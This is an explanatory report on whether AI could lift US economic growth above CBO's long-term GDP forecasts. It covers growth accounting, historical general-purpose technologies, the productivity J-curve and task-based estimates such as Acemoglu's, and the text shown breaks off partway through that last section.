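# Whether AI could push economic growth above long-term GDP forecasts, and how forecasters revise after new technology

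## What a long-term GDP forecast assumes and what it takes to exceed it

A long-term GDP forecast projects an economy's total output ten or more years ahead. Governments use these forecasts to plan budgets and borrowing, and businesses use them to judge how large their markets will be. For the United States, forecasts usually put growth at about 2 percent a year after inflation. Artificial intelligence (AI) could push growth above that rate. Whether it does, by how much and for how long depends partly on what AI can do and partly on what forecasters have already assumed.

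The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that advises the US Congress on the budget, bases its federal budget outlook on its own economic forecast. Part of that forecast is potential output, the GDP an economy can sustain when it uses its labour and capital at normal rates. Actual GDP falls below potential output in recessions and rises above it in booms. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (February 2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that actual GDP will grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and by 1.8 percent a year after that.

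Nobody observes potential output directly, so there is no true value against which to check an estimate of it, as Guisinger, Owyang and Shell (2018) point out in *Comparing Measures of Potential Output*. Estimates can change even for years long past. In February 2023, CBO (2023) put potential growth in 1982–1990 at 3.2 percent a year and labour force growth at 1.6 percent; by 2026, it had revised these to 3.1 and 1.4 percent.

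The newer figures come from the CBO director's March testimony to a Senate subcommittee. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026) splits potential growth into labour force growth and growth in output per member of the labour force.

| Period | Potential GDP | Potential labour force | Output per labour force member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1974–1981 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
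| 1982–1990 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1991–2001 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2002–2007 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2008–2025 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2026–2030, projected | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2031–2036, projected | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

*Percent a year. Rounding keeps some rows from adding exactly.*

Potential growth in the early 2030s is forecast to be 1.6 percentage points slower than in the 1990s, and slower labour force growth accounts for one point of that drop. The forecast is low more because the population is ageing than because innovation is weak. Productivity growth, where a new technology would show up, is forecast to be slightly higher in 2026–2030 than in either of the table's earlier periods since 2001.

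### The accounting behind the number

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. CBO's last column shows a similar measure, output per labour force member, which also changes when people work longer or shorter weeks. Labour productivity can rise in two ways. Employers can give each worker more equipment, software or buildings, which economists call capital deepening. Or the economy can get more out of its existing labour and capital through better methods, better organisation or new knowledge, which raises total factor productivity (TFP). Economists measure TFP growth as the output growth that remains after they account for the growth of labour and capital. AI can raise productivity in both ways. A company that buys servers and AI software adds to its capital. If it then reorganises the work and gets more from the same staff and servers, the gain counts as TFP growth.

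Growth accounting puts these pieces together. It starts from a production function, a formula that ties output Y to capital K, labour L and the TFP level A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of national income, roughly one third. In growth rates the formula becomes a sum:

growth of GDP = (1−α) × growth of labour + α × growth of capital + growth of TFP

Subtracting labour growth from both sides gives the version for productivity:

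growth of productivity = α × (growth of capital − growth of labour) + growth of TFP

CBO's figures for 2031–2036 supply most of the terms. GDP grows by 1.8 percent and the labour force by 0.4 percent, and labour's two-thirds share turns that 0.4 into a contribution of about 0.3 point. American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics*, a commentary from a centre-right think tank, gives CBO's TFP growth as 1.1 percent. That rate needs scaling down, because CBO measures TFP only in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up roughly three quarters of GDP, and national accountants assume that productivity in government and households does not grow at all. For the whole economy it comes to about 0.8 point. Capital must then account for the rest:

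1.8 = 0.3 (labour) + 0.7 (capital) + 0.8 (TFP)

If capital contributes 0.7 point and has a one-third share, the capital stock must grow by about 2.1 percent a year. The 1.4 percent productivity forecast divides into about 0.6 point from capital deepening and 0.8 point from TFP. Each figure could be off by a tenth or two of a point, because the numbers are rounded and capital is calculated as the remainder. They are accurate enough to show that TFP is the largest single item in the forecast, and it is also the one forecasters understand least.

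### How CBO builds the forecast

*CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025), presented at a seminar for business economists, explains that CBO uses a Solow-type growth model to forecast potential output and a standard macroeconomic model to forecast actual output. The growth model is named after the economist Robert Solow, who in the 1950s worked out how saving, population and technology together determine growth.

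CBO starts its forecast by projecting births, deaths and immigration, and then the share of adults who will work or look for work. It expects that share to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036. From 2030 on, it expects more deaths than births each year, which leaves immigration as the only source of population growth.

For TFP, CBO takes a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years and carries it forward. If a policy or an economic change is very different from anything in those 25 years, staff estimate its effect separately and add it. Betz's examples are mostly small. CBO estimates that $500 billion of extra federal infrastructure spending would raise GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if Congress cut other spending to pay for it, and by 0.05 percent if it borrowed the money. The recent surge in immigration lowered TFP because the new workers were younger and less educated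 than average, but it also raised TFP because they included scientists and engineers, who add slowly to innovation. CBO also now adds a modest amount for generative AI.

Capital depends on the other two, because part of each year's output is invested and adds to the capital stock used to produce the next year's output. If AI raises TFP, output rises, investment rises with it, and the extra capital raises output further. Once capital has caught up, which takes decades, each additional point of TFP growth produces 1/(1−α) points of GDP growth, or 1.5 when α is one third. Half a point of extra GDP growth therefore requires half a point of extra TFP growth at the start, but a third of a point in the long run.

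The last step is to get from potential to actual GDP. For about the first half of the ten-year window, CBO estimates the business cycle as well as potential. For the second half, it does not try to predict booms and recessions and bases GDP growth on potential. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) describes the same division for the current baseline, with a short-run model for the first five years and estimates of economic capacity for the next five. Throughout, CBO assumes that current law stays in place and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes (CBO, 2026). If it aims well, the economy should exceed the forecast about half the time, even without any special technology.

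CBO carries forward the 25-year average of TFP growth. A window ending in 2025 goes back to the last years of the internet boom and includes broadband, smartphones, cloud computing and online retail, along with the weak decade after the 2008 financial crisis. The average already includes whatever those technologies added to measured TFP, so by carrying it forward CBO assumes that something as useful will keep arriving. If AI supplied the entire 1.1 percent of yearly TFP growth in the 2030s while every other source of improvement stopped, AI would be the most important technology in the economy, but growth would only match the forecast. To exceed it, AI has to add more than past inventions did, or other improvements have to continue as before alongside it.

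The averaging also makes the forecast change slowly. If all 25 years counted equally, one year in which TFP grew a percentage point faster than usual would raise the projection by 0.04 points, and five such years in a row would raise it by 0.2. CBO's long-run figures have been steady. In February 2023 it projected potential growth of 1.8 percent, labour force growth of 0.4 percent and productivity growth of 1.4 percent for 2023–2032, the same rates it now projects for 2031–2036.

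Cato Institute's *Could CBO Be Underestimating GDP Growth* calls the extrapolation of historical trends "lazy" and blames CBO for missing growth of 4.4 percent a year in both 1983–1989 and 1996–2000. CBO extrapolates because TFP is, according to a methods paper that the Cato piece quotes, "by definition, a measure of unexplained growth in output". A forecaster who cannot explain the past rate has little basis for predicting a different one, and using the historical average avoids guessing which inventions will matter. But the average lags when the trend changes. CBO's staff have been reworking this part of the forecast. Betz spoke of finding better ways to fit recent policies and other factors into the baseline, and TFP forecasting was first on the agenda when CBO (2025) convened its outside advisers that October.

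### Three ways to end up above the forecast

If the economy grows by 2.3 percent a year instead of the forecast 1.8 percent, GDP after ten years is 5 percent above the forecast level ((1.023/1.018)^10 = 1.05). FRED's *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's copy of the CBO series, shows potential output reaching about $29.4 trillion in late 2036, in 2017 dollars. Five percent of that is nearly $1.5 trillion a year, or a little over $4,000 per resident.

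An economy can reach that 5 percent in two ways. In the first, AI makes a fixed set of tasks cheaper, and firms take ten years to adopt it. After that, growth returns to 1.8 percent, but GDP stays permanently 5 percent higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. In the second, called a growth effect, AI permanently makes the economy improve faster, for instance by making research more productive, and growth stays at 2.3 percent.

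An economy can also grow faster than forecast for a few years without ending up larger than forecast. For example, if heavy spending lifts growth to 2.8 percent for three years, and growth then drops to about 1.4 percent for seven years as the spending fades, GDP is back at the forecast level by year ten.

| Percent above a 1.8 percent growth path | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
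| Three-year boom that fades | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level effect: 5 percent gain spread over ten years | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Growth effect: 2.3 percent a year for good | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 15.8 |

After three years, the boom looks like the best of the three. The level effect and the growth effect are identical for the first decade, so even perfect GDP data from those ten years could not distinguish them. The difference matters a great deal for a thirty-year debt projection but hardly at all for a ten-year budget. A claim such as "AI will add half a point to growth" is therefore incomplete without a duration.

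With the labour force growing by 0.4 percent a year, GDP growth of 2.3 percent requires output per labour force member to rise by about 1.9 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent. The closest match in CBO's record is 1991–2001, when it rose by 2.0 percent a year. A 5 percent gain by the mid-2030s therefore requires productivity to grow for a decade almost as fast as it did when most offices adopted the personal computer and the internet.

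The White House forecasts considerably faster growth. *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), a chapter by the Council of Economic Advisers in the annual Economic Report of the President, projects that GDP will grow by an average of 3.0 percent a year through 2036. After ten years at that rate, GDP would be about 12 percent higher than if it had grown by 1.8 percent a year. The Council expects population growth of only 0.5 percent and a slight fall in the share of adults in the labour force, so nearly all the growth has to come from productivity, which it projects will rise by 2.9 percent a year. It credits deregulation, tax cuts that encourage investment, and AI, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

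The American Action Forum compares the Council's 2.9 percent with CBO's 1.4 percent, which makes the two forecasts look further apart than they are. The Council's figure is for growth in output per hour in nonfarm business. The Council subtracts half a point to get a figure for the whole economy, including government and households, which reduces the gap to about one point a year. That is still very large. Nonfarm productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1953 to 2019, and according to the Council, the last long stretch of growth near 2.9 percent was 1948–1963.

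### People, spending and potential

GDP can also exceed a forecast because there are more people than expected. In the table of CBO's estimates, for example, potential GDP grew by 3.1 percent a year in both 1974–1981 and 1982–1990. In the first period, the large postwar generation was entering the labour force, and output per labour force member rose by only 0.7 percent a year. In the second, it rose by 1.7 percent a year, so living standards had far more room to rise.

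In the coming decades, a nearly flat labour force could keep total GDP from exceeding forecasts even if AI raises output per worker substantially. CBO projects that the US population will grow from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, or about 0.14 percent a year, so almost all of its projected GDP growth is growth per person. In *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, Murray and Vidangos (2026) expect the labour force to almost stop growing in the near term as immigration falls and the population ages. In the Federal Reserve data behind their note, potential labour force growth drops from 1.1 percent in 2024 to 0.04 percent in 2026, and potential GDP growth from over 2.5 percent to just under 1.5 percent. If the labour force stayed nearly flat, productivity would have to grow by 1.8 percent a year for GDP to meet CBO's forecast for the 2030s.

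GDP per person better measures how a technology has affected living standards, but governments tax total GDP and compare their debts with it. Output per hour can diverge from both. If AI displaced workers who then found no other job, output per hour might jump while output per person barely moved.

Temporary changes in demand also need to be set aside. When households, firms or the government suddenly spend more, businesses lengthen shifts, hire the unemployed and run machines harder. GDP rises above its potential, the level the economy can sustain, and growth later falls back. CBO's forecast for 2026 includes a good deal of this temporary growth. The federal shutdown cut annualised growth to an estimated 1.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, and CBO expected 2.9 percent in the next quarter as delayed spending arrived. The 2025 tax and spending law raises both demand and potential GDP.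 Its boost to demand fades in 2027 and 2028, while the labour supply and investment it encourages add to potential GDP and last longer. Data centre construction can also raise both, but it counts as spending from the day building starts, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.

One year of strong growth is therefore weak evidence that long-run growth has risen. For 2026, CBO puts the chance of growth between 0.5 and 3.9 percent at roughly two in three, and that range includes both its own long-run forecast and the White House's. Over a decade the swings mostly cancel out, but forecasters also revise their estimates of potential output, which can hide a lasting change. According to Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, CBO in 2007 expected US output in 2017 to be about 13 percent higher than it turned out to be. After the 2008 crisis, the agency gradually cut its estimates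 of potential output, until most of the gap between potential and actual GDP appeared to have closed. The same could happen in reverse if AI raised output by 5 percent and CBO raised its estimate of potential to match. GDP in 2036 would then be close to the new estimate, and the gain would show up only in a comparison with the forecast published in 2026.

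## Whether general-purpose technologies have raised long-run growth

CBO's forecast already assumes that technology will keep improving about as fast as it has over the past 25 years. Economists who expect AI to speed up that improvement often compare it with steam, electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies. The standard definition comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) restates it as three tests: the technology spreads through most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the industries that use it.

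A general-purpose technology could matter for growth because it leads to further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that when the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. Electric motors, for example, cut factories' energy costs and also let engineers design more efficient factories.

Steam was slow to meet the tests for a general-purpose technology. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam engines of the early twentieth century burned about a fifteenth as much coal per horsepower as those in use before James Watt patented his design in 1769. Steam also made railways and steamships possible. But in 1870, a century after Watt's patent, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any. Electricity spread more widely, and computers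 more widely still. Chips became cheaper and faster for decades, and software and the internet developed around them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI appears to pass all three tests. Consumers and firms are adopting it quickly. Companies are building coding assistants, search tools and new chips around it. The models are improving fast, and one estimate in the paper is that better algorithms make them three times more efficient each year. AI also speeds up research, which could make it different from earlier general-purpose technologies.

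Breadth of use is the least settled test, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but find only small effects so far. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread.

### What steam and computers added

Growth accounting can isolate one technology's contribution to labour productivity by treating its equipment as a separate kind of capital. The technology contributes through capital deepening, as workers get more of the equipment, and through TFP growth, as firms become more efficient at making or running it.

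Crafts's figures for British steam engines in 1870–1910 illustrate the method. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and income from steam engines made up 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives capital deepening's contribution, 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell over the period, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. That saved about £38 million a year by 1910 on nearly 9.7 million horsepower, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving adds 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14. Railways, which Crafts counts as part of steam technology, added another 0.07.

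Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel applied a similar method to computers, using US data. They counted hardware, software and communications equipment as separate kinds of capital. They inferred efficiency gains in making these goods from prices, reasoning that if computers become cheaper while the inputs used to make them do not, the manufacturers must have become more efficient. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) extended the estimates to 2012.

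| Technology | Period | Contribution to labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

*Percentage points a year. The US figures cover nonfarm business. The last row uses later data and slightly different methods.*

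Computers raised labour productivity roughly as much in under three decades as steam did in eight. In total, steam raised British labour productivity by about 22 percent between 1830 and 1910, and computers raised it in US business by about 30 percent between 1974 and 2001. Part of the difference arises because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality much more fully than anyone can adjust the prices of steam engines. Crafts puts the effect at a little under 0.2 points a year, and removing it would lower the computer total to about 24 percent. Steam never added as much per year as computers did even in 1974–1990, when economists were puzzled that computers seemed to be doing so little.

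The time from invention to peak contribution also differed greatly. Steam's contribution peaked in 1850–1870. Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years in his working paper and about 100 in the published article (Crafts 2004). Thomas Newcomen had built a working engine earlier, in 1712. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power stayed competitive for many uses, and steam did not match it in total horsepower until 1830. Textile mills could not use high-pressure engines profitably until better boilers arrived in the 1840s.

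For computers, the lag before the peak in the late 1990s depends on which invention you count from. The peak came about 50 years after the first electronic computers, 25 years after the microprocessor and 15 years after the personal computer became common. The same problem arises with AI. A forecaster who counts from the neural networks of the 1950s would expect the peak decades earlier than one who counts from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

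The computer boom also ended quickly. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2012 that the information technology revolution was mostly over and had raised productivity growth for only about a decade. Byrne and colleagues' accounting supports his timing: after 2004, the contribution of computers fell slightly below its 1974–1995 level, though it still made up more than a third of labour productivity growth. Part of the fall came from manufacturers moving abroad. Between 2000 and 2012, the share of US business output from computer hardware, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent, so efficiency gains in making them counted for less in US figures.

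Byrne and colleagues disagreed with Gordon about the future. They argued that official price indexes had missed much of the continuing progress in chips, and they projected that labour productivity in nonfarm business would grow 1.8 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent if faster progress in computing spurred innovation elsewhere. Subtracting half a point to convert these figures to the whole economy puts the main projection close to CBO's estimate of 1.3 percent for 2008–2025, and the optimistic one well above it. Smartphones, cloud computing and faster chips kept productivity growing, but not as fast as in the late 1990s.

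### Electricity and the redesigned factory

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that is slow to raise productivity. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay, cites figures from the economic historian Paul David showing that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, about two decades after the light bulb. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened.

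David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay by how factories used power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners often built upwards to keep the shafts short, and the walls had to be strong enough to bear the shafts' weight. When electric motors arrived, most owners kept this layout because scrapping a building that still worked made little financial sense. They used a motor to turn each section of shaft, which saved some energy but left the machines where they were.

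Cheaper electricity from large regional power stations and an investment boom in the 1920s led firms to build new plants in which each machine had its own motor. These plants could be light, single-storey buildings, with the machines placed in the order of the work so that materials did not double back. Workers could stop or rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

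Over the same decade, TFP in US manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Manufacturers also needed less capital per unit of output, since output rose faster than the stock of buildings and machines in 15 of 17 industry groups.

David and Wright's figure covers everything that made factories more efficient, so it is not comparable with the estimates for steam and computers, but it does give a rough upper limit for electricity's contribution. Manufacturing then produced about a quarter of national income, so a rise of four to five points in its TFP growth would have added a little over one point a year to TFP growth in the whole economy. Electricity accounts for only part of that. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the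 laws that followed, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 percent faster than prices over ten years. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which David and Wright regard as a largely separate cause of the surge. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used the same accounting method for electricity, steam and computers and concluded that computers' contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

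Other countries got less out of the same technology. British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–1937, still far short of the American surge. David and Wright point to American managers' long experience of high wages and to the country's many high school graduates, who could learn new routines quickly.

In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) go further and doubt that the idea of a general-purpose technology explains growth at all. They compared electricity use per factory worker and labour productivity in five countries. Britain, France, Germany and Japan electrified along similar paths, but with different results. The productivity trend improved between the wars in Britain and Japan. French productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and stagnated in the 1930s. Germany's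 growth was somewhat faster than before 1914, but not by enough to stand out from the usual swings.

Ristuccia and Solomou also looked at 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so differences in electricity use could account for about 5 percent of the variation in productivity growth. This is a weak test of a theory that predicts long delays, because it covers only five years of the Great Depression and a factory's electricity use does not show whether the owner had redesigned it. Germany's record is also hard to interpret, because it came soon after a war and hyperinflation. Their earlier paper, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), was more favourable to the theory. It found that faster productivity growth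 accompanied electrification in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany.

Comparisons within the United States give better evidence that electricity itself raised productivity. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues used county-level industry data from 1890 to 1940 to compare places closer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants, and industries that had used more or less energy before electricity arrived. Labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher where electricity came early and mattered most. This conflicts with the idea that every adopter had to wait decades to benefit. The national figures could still have lagged because cheap power took decades to reach most factories.

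If the same is true of AI, early adopters should show gains well before the national statistics do. But classifying AI as a general-purpose technology does not establish how large the national gain will be. Ristuccia and Solomou object that the theory emphasises how widely a technology spreads and neglects how much it raises productivity in each use and how quickly firms adopt it. The term is also used loosely. Ristuccia and Solomou cite a survey of eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies, and only steam, electricity and computers appeared on all of them. Other candidates have included lasers and the factory system. David and Wright find the concept useful but worried that history may be too short to contain so many technological revolutions.

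### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can miss part of what firms produce while they reorganise around a new technology. A company that adopts AI has to train staff, rewrite procedures and find out which tasks the system does well. This work costs money and has lasting value, but national accountants mostly do not count it as investment. They record the hours worked and the drop in sales, so measured productivity falls. Years later, the new procedures raise sales. Because the accountants never recorded the earlier investment, the extra output looks like a pure gain in efficiency. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it.

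Suppose a company has sales of $100 million a year. For two years, it takes 5 percent of its staff off their normal work to redesign its operations around AI. Sales drop to $95 million a year, while the reassigned staff produce new procedures and skills worth $5 million a year. In the third year, everyone goes back to normal work, and the new procedures lift sales to $102 million.

| | Sales, $ million | Uncounted investment, $ million | Measured TFP | True TFP |
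|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Year 3 | 102 | 0 | 102 | 100 |

*Hours and recorded capital stay the same throughout. The new procedures are assumed to start paying off in year 3.*

Measured TFP falls by 5 percent and then jumps by more than 7 percent. True TFP does not change, because the extra $2 million in year 3 is an ordinary return on $10 million of earlier investment. If the company's sales rose to $105 million instead, true TFP would rise by about 3 percent, but measured TFP would jump by more than 10 percent from year 2.

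For a whole economy, the error in TFP growth depends on how fast the uncounted investment is growing. In simplified form, the equation in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = h × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here h is uncounted investment as a share of measured output, and the terms in brackets are the growth rates of investment in the new technology and of the stock it has built up. If uncounted AI investment equals 1 percent of GDP and grows by 40 percent a year, while the stock grows by 15 percent, measured TFP growth is 0.25 percentage points a year too low. If ten years later the investment equals 2 percent of GDP and grows by 2 percent a year, while the stock grows by 12 percent, measured TFP growth is 0.2 percentage points too high. The error disappears once the investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even if firms continue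 to invest heavily.

Hidden capital can't be observed directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from stock prices. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that accountants have missed. In their data, each extra dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $1.90 to $3.00 of extra market value. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method overestimates hidden capital, so it is less reliable during an AI stock boom.

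In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that including hidden investment in software and computer hardware put US TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The published article by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) also reports the 15.9 percent figure. The increase from 11.3 to 15.9 percent implies that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years, which is large compared with the usual growth rate of around 1 percent. But the statistics had also missed some growth before 2004, so the correction raises the level of productivity much more than it explains why growth slowed.

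For AI, the effect was small at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that average GDP growth was 0.55 points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, equal to about $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies had invested only $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment could explain the whole shortfall only if it added $2.70 to $4.10 for each of those dollars. They thought that was plausible for 2017, because studies of earlier computers had found even higher ratios. But hidden investment could not explain much of the weakness in earlier years, when AI spending was far smaller. AI investment has since grown enormously, so hidden investment may have grown too.

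Weak productivity growth could mean that AI has failed or that a boom is still to come, since a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in its early years as one that eventually does. If measured productivity does surge later, part of the surge will be the return on money that firms spent years before.

### The steady 2 percent

US GDP per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year since 1870. Factories electrified, cars replaced horses and offices computerised, yet growth kept returning to about the same rate. By the economist Charles Jones's figures, it was somewhat faster after 1929 (about 2.2 percent a year) than before (about 1.8 percent). Electricity may have contributed to the increase, but so may mass schooling and the rise of industrial research laboratories. Computers brought no lasting increase in growth. CBO estimates that productivity has grown more slowly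 since 2001 than it did in the 1990s.

If technologies as important as electricity and the computer did not permanently raise the growth rate, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks that AI will. The historical record is easier to reconcile with a series of level effects, in which each technology raises output without permanently raising its growth rate.

The usual reply is that growth would have fallen without the new technologies. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes more and more research to keep growth steady. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine, and estimated that research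 productivity in the US economy as a whole had halved about every 13 years.

Their reasoning starts from a simple identity:

growth from new ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity halves every 13 years, the number of researchers has to grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep growth constant. If the number stopped growing, growth from new ideas would fall by half in 13 years. A general-purpose technology can slow the decline in research productivity by opening up new problems that are still easy to solve. For example, engineers who had run out of ways to improve belts and shafts could work on improving electric motors.

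The computer figures give the reply some support. Subtracting the contribution of computers from total labour productivity growth in US business leaves 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–1990, 0.67 in 1991–1995 and 0.64 in 1996–2001. The remainder barely changed, so by this accounting the boom of the late 1990s came entirely from computers. According to Byrne and colleagues, labour productivity has grown by about 2¼ percent a year on average since 1889. Other sources of growth had evidently weakened well before the 1990s, and computers temporarily made up the shortfall.

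But the subtraction does not show how fast the economy would have grown without computers because, as Crafts warns, growth accounting measures only what a technology contributed. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, and some of the engineers who designed chips would have improved something else. Growth would probably have been higher than two thirds of a point, but nobody knows by how much. The same is true of electricity and steam, so we cannot tell from the historical record whether general-purpose technologies raised growth or only kept it from falling.

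### What this means for an extrapolated trend

A forecaster who believes that growth returns to its old rate regardless of technology should make little or no permanent adjustment for AI, but a temporary boom could still matter a great deal. US business productivity grew by 2.43 percent a year in 1996–2001, up from 1.54 percent in the previous five years. After six years, productivity was a little over 5 percent above the earlier trend, about the same gain as an extra half a percentage point of growth a year for a decade. AI could therefore push GDP well above a ten-year forecast without changing the growth rate that a thirty-year forecast should use for its later decades.

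A forecaster who believes that ideas are getting harder to find should worry that the extrapolated trend is too high. Suppose the sources of the 1.4 percent productivity growth that CBO forecasts for the early 2030s produce 2 percent less growth each year than the year before. This rate is made up, and it is much slower than the decline that Bloom and his co-authors measured because the number of researchers should continue to grow. The 1.4 percent would fall to about 1.1 percent after ten years and to less than 0.8 percent after thirty. AI would have to add more than a quarter of a point to growth by the tenth year, and over 0.6 points by the thirtieth, just to keep productivity growing as forecast. If AI added nothing, GDP would be about 1.5 percent below the forecast after ten years.

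On this view, it makes sense to add to CBO's 25-year average only the part of AI's contribution that is left after replacing those fading sources. An ageing population increases the amount AI must replace, because a labour force that barely grows cannot keep supplying more researchers for long unless AI does some of their work.

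## Estimates of what AI adds to growth over ten years

The amounts that steam, electricity and computers added to growth varied widely, and AI's contribution could fall anywhere in that range. Since 2024, several economists have instead estimated AI's contribution by listing the tasks people do at work, estimating how many of them AI can make cheaper, and adding up the savings. Two of the best-known estimates use the same formula, but one is ten times the other.

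### From cheaper tasks to higher productivity

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of all costs. Suppose that reviewing contracts makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent less labour and capital, so TFP is 0.2 percent higher. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives:

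TFP gain ≈ share of costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Hulten's theorem assumes that the savings are small, because a large saving changes the cost shares. If contract review became almost free and clients wanted few extra reviews, it would shrink as a share of costs, and further savings on it would hardly matter. If clients ordered many more reviews, the share would grow and the formula would underestimate the gain. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with the exact solution of a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. When AI cut costs by about a third on 12 percent of the work people did, the formula gave a TFP gain of 3.2 percent and the exact solution gave 2.9 percent, a small difference compared with the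 disagreements over the formula's inputs.

The theorem also assumes efficient markets, in which workers and capital are already employed where they are worth most, and soon find equally valuable uses when AI frees them. If the contract reviewers stay unemployed, their employers save money but GDP does not rise. The formula can also underestimate the gain, for example if people leave a badly run industry for a better one. Finally, it covers only tasks that people already do, so it leaves out any service that nobody could offer before AI.

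### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He split each of the formula's two terms into two parts.

| Input | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of the economy affected |
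| Saving in labour costs on the affected tasks | 27% | |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 14.4% saving in total costs |
| TFP gain over ten years | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

A gain of 0.66 percent over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Once capital has adjusted, that would raise GDP growth by about 0.1 point, from the 1.8 percent CBO forecasts for the early 2030s to 1.9 percent.

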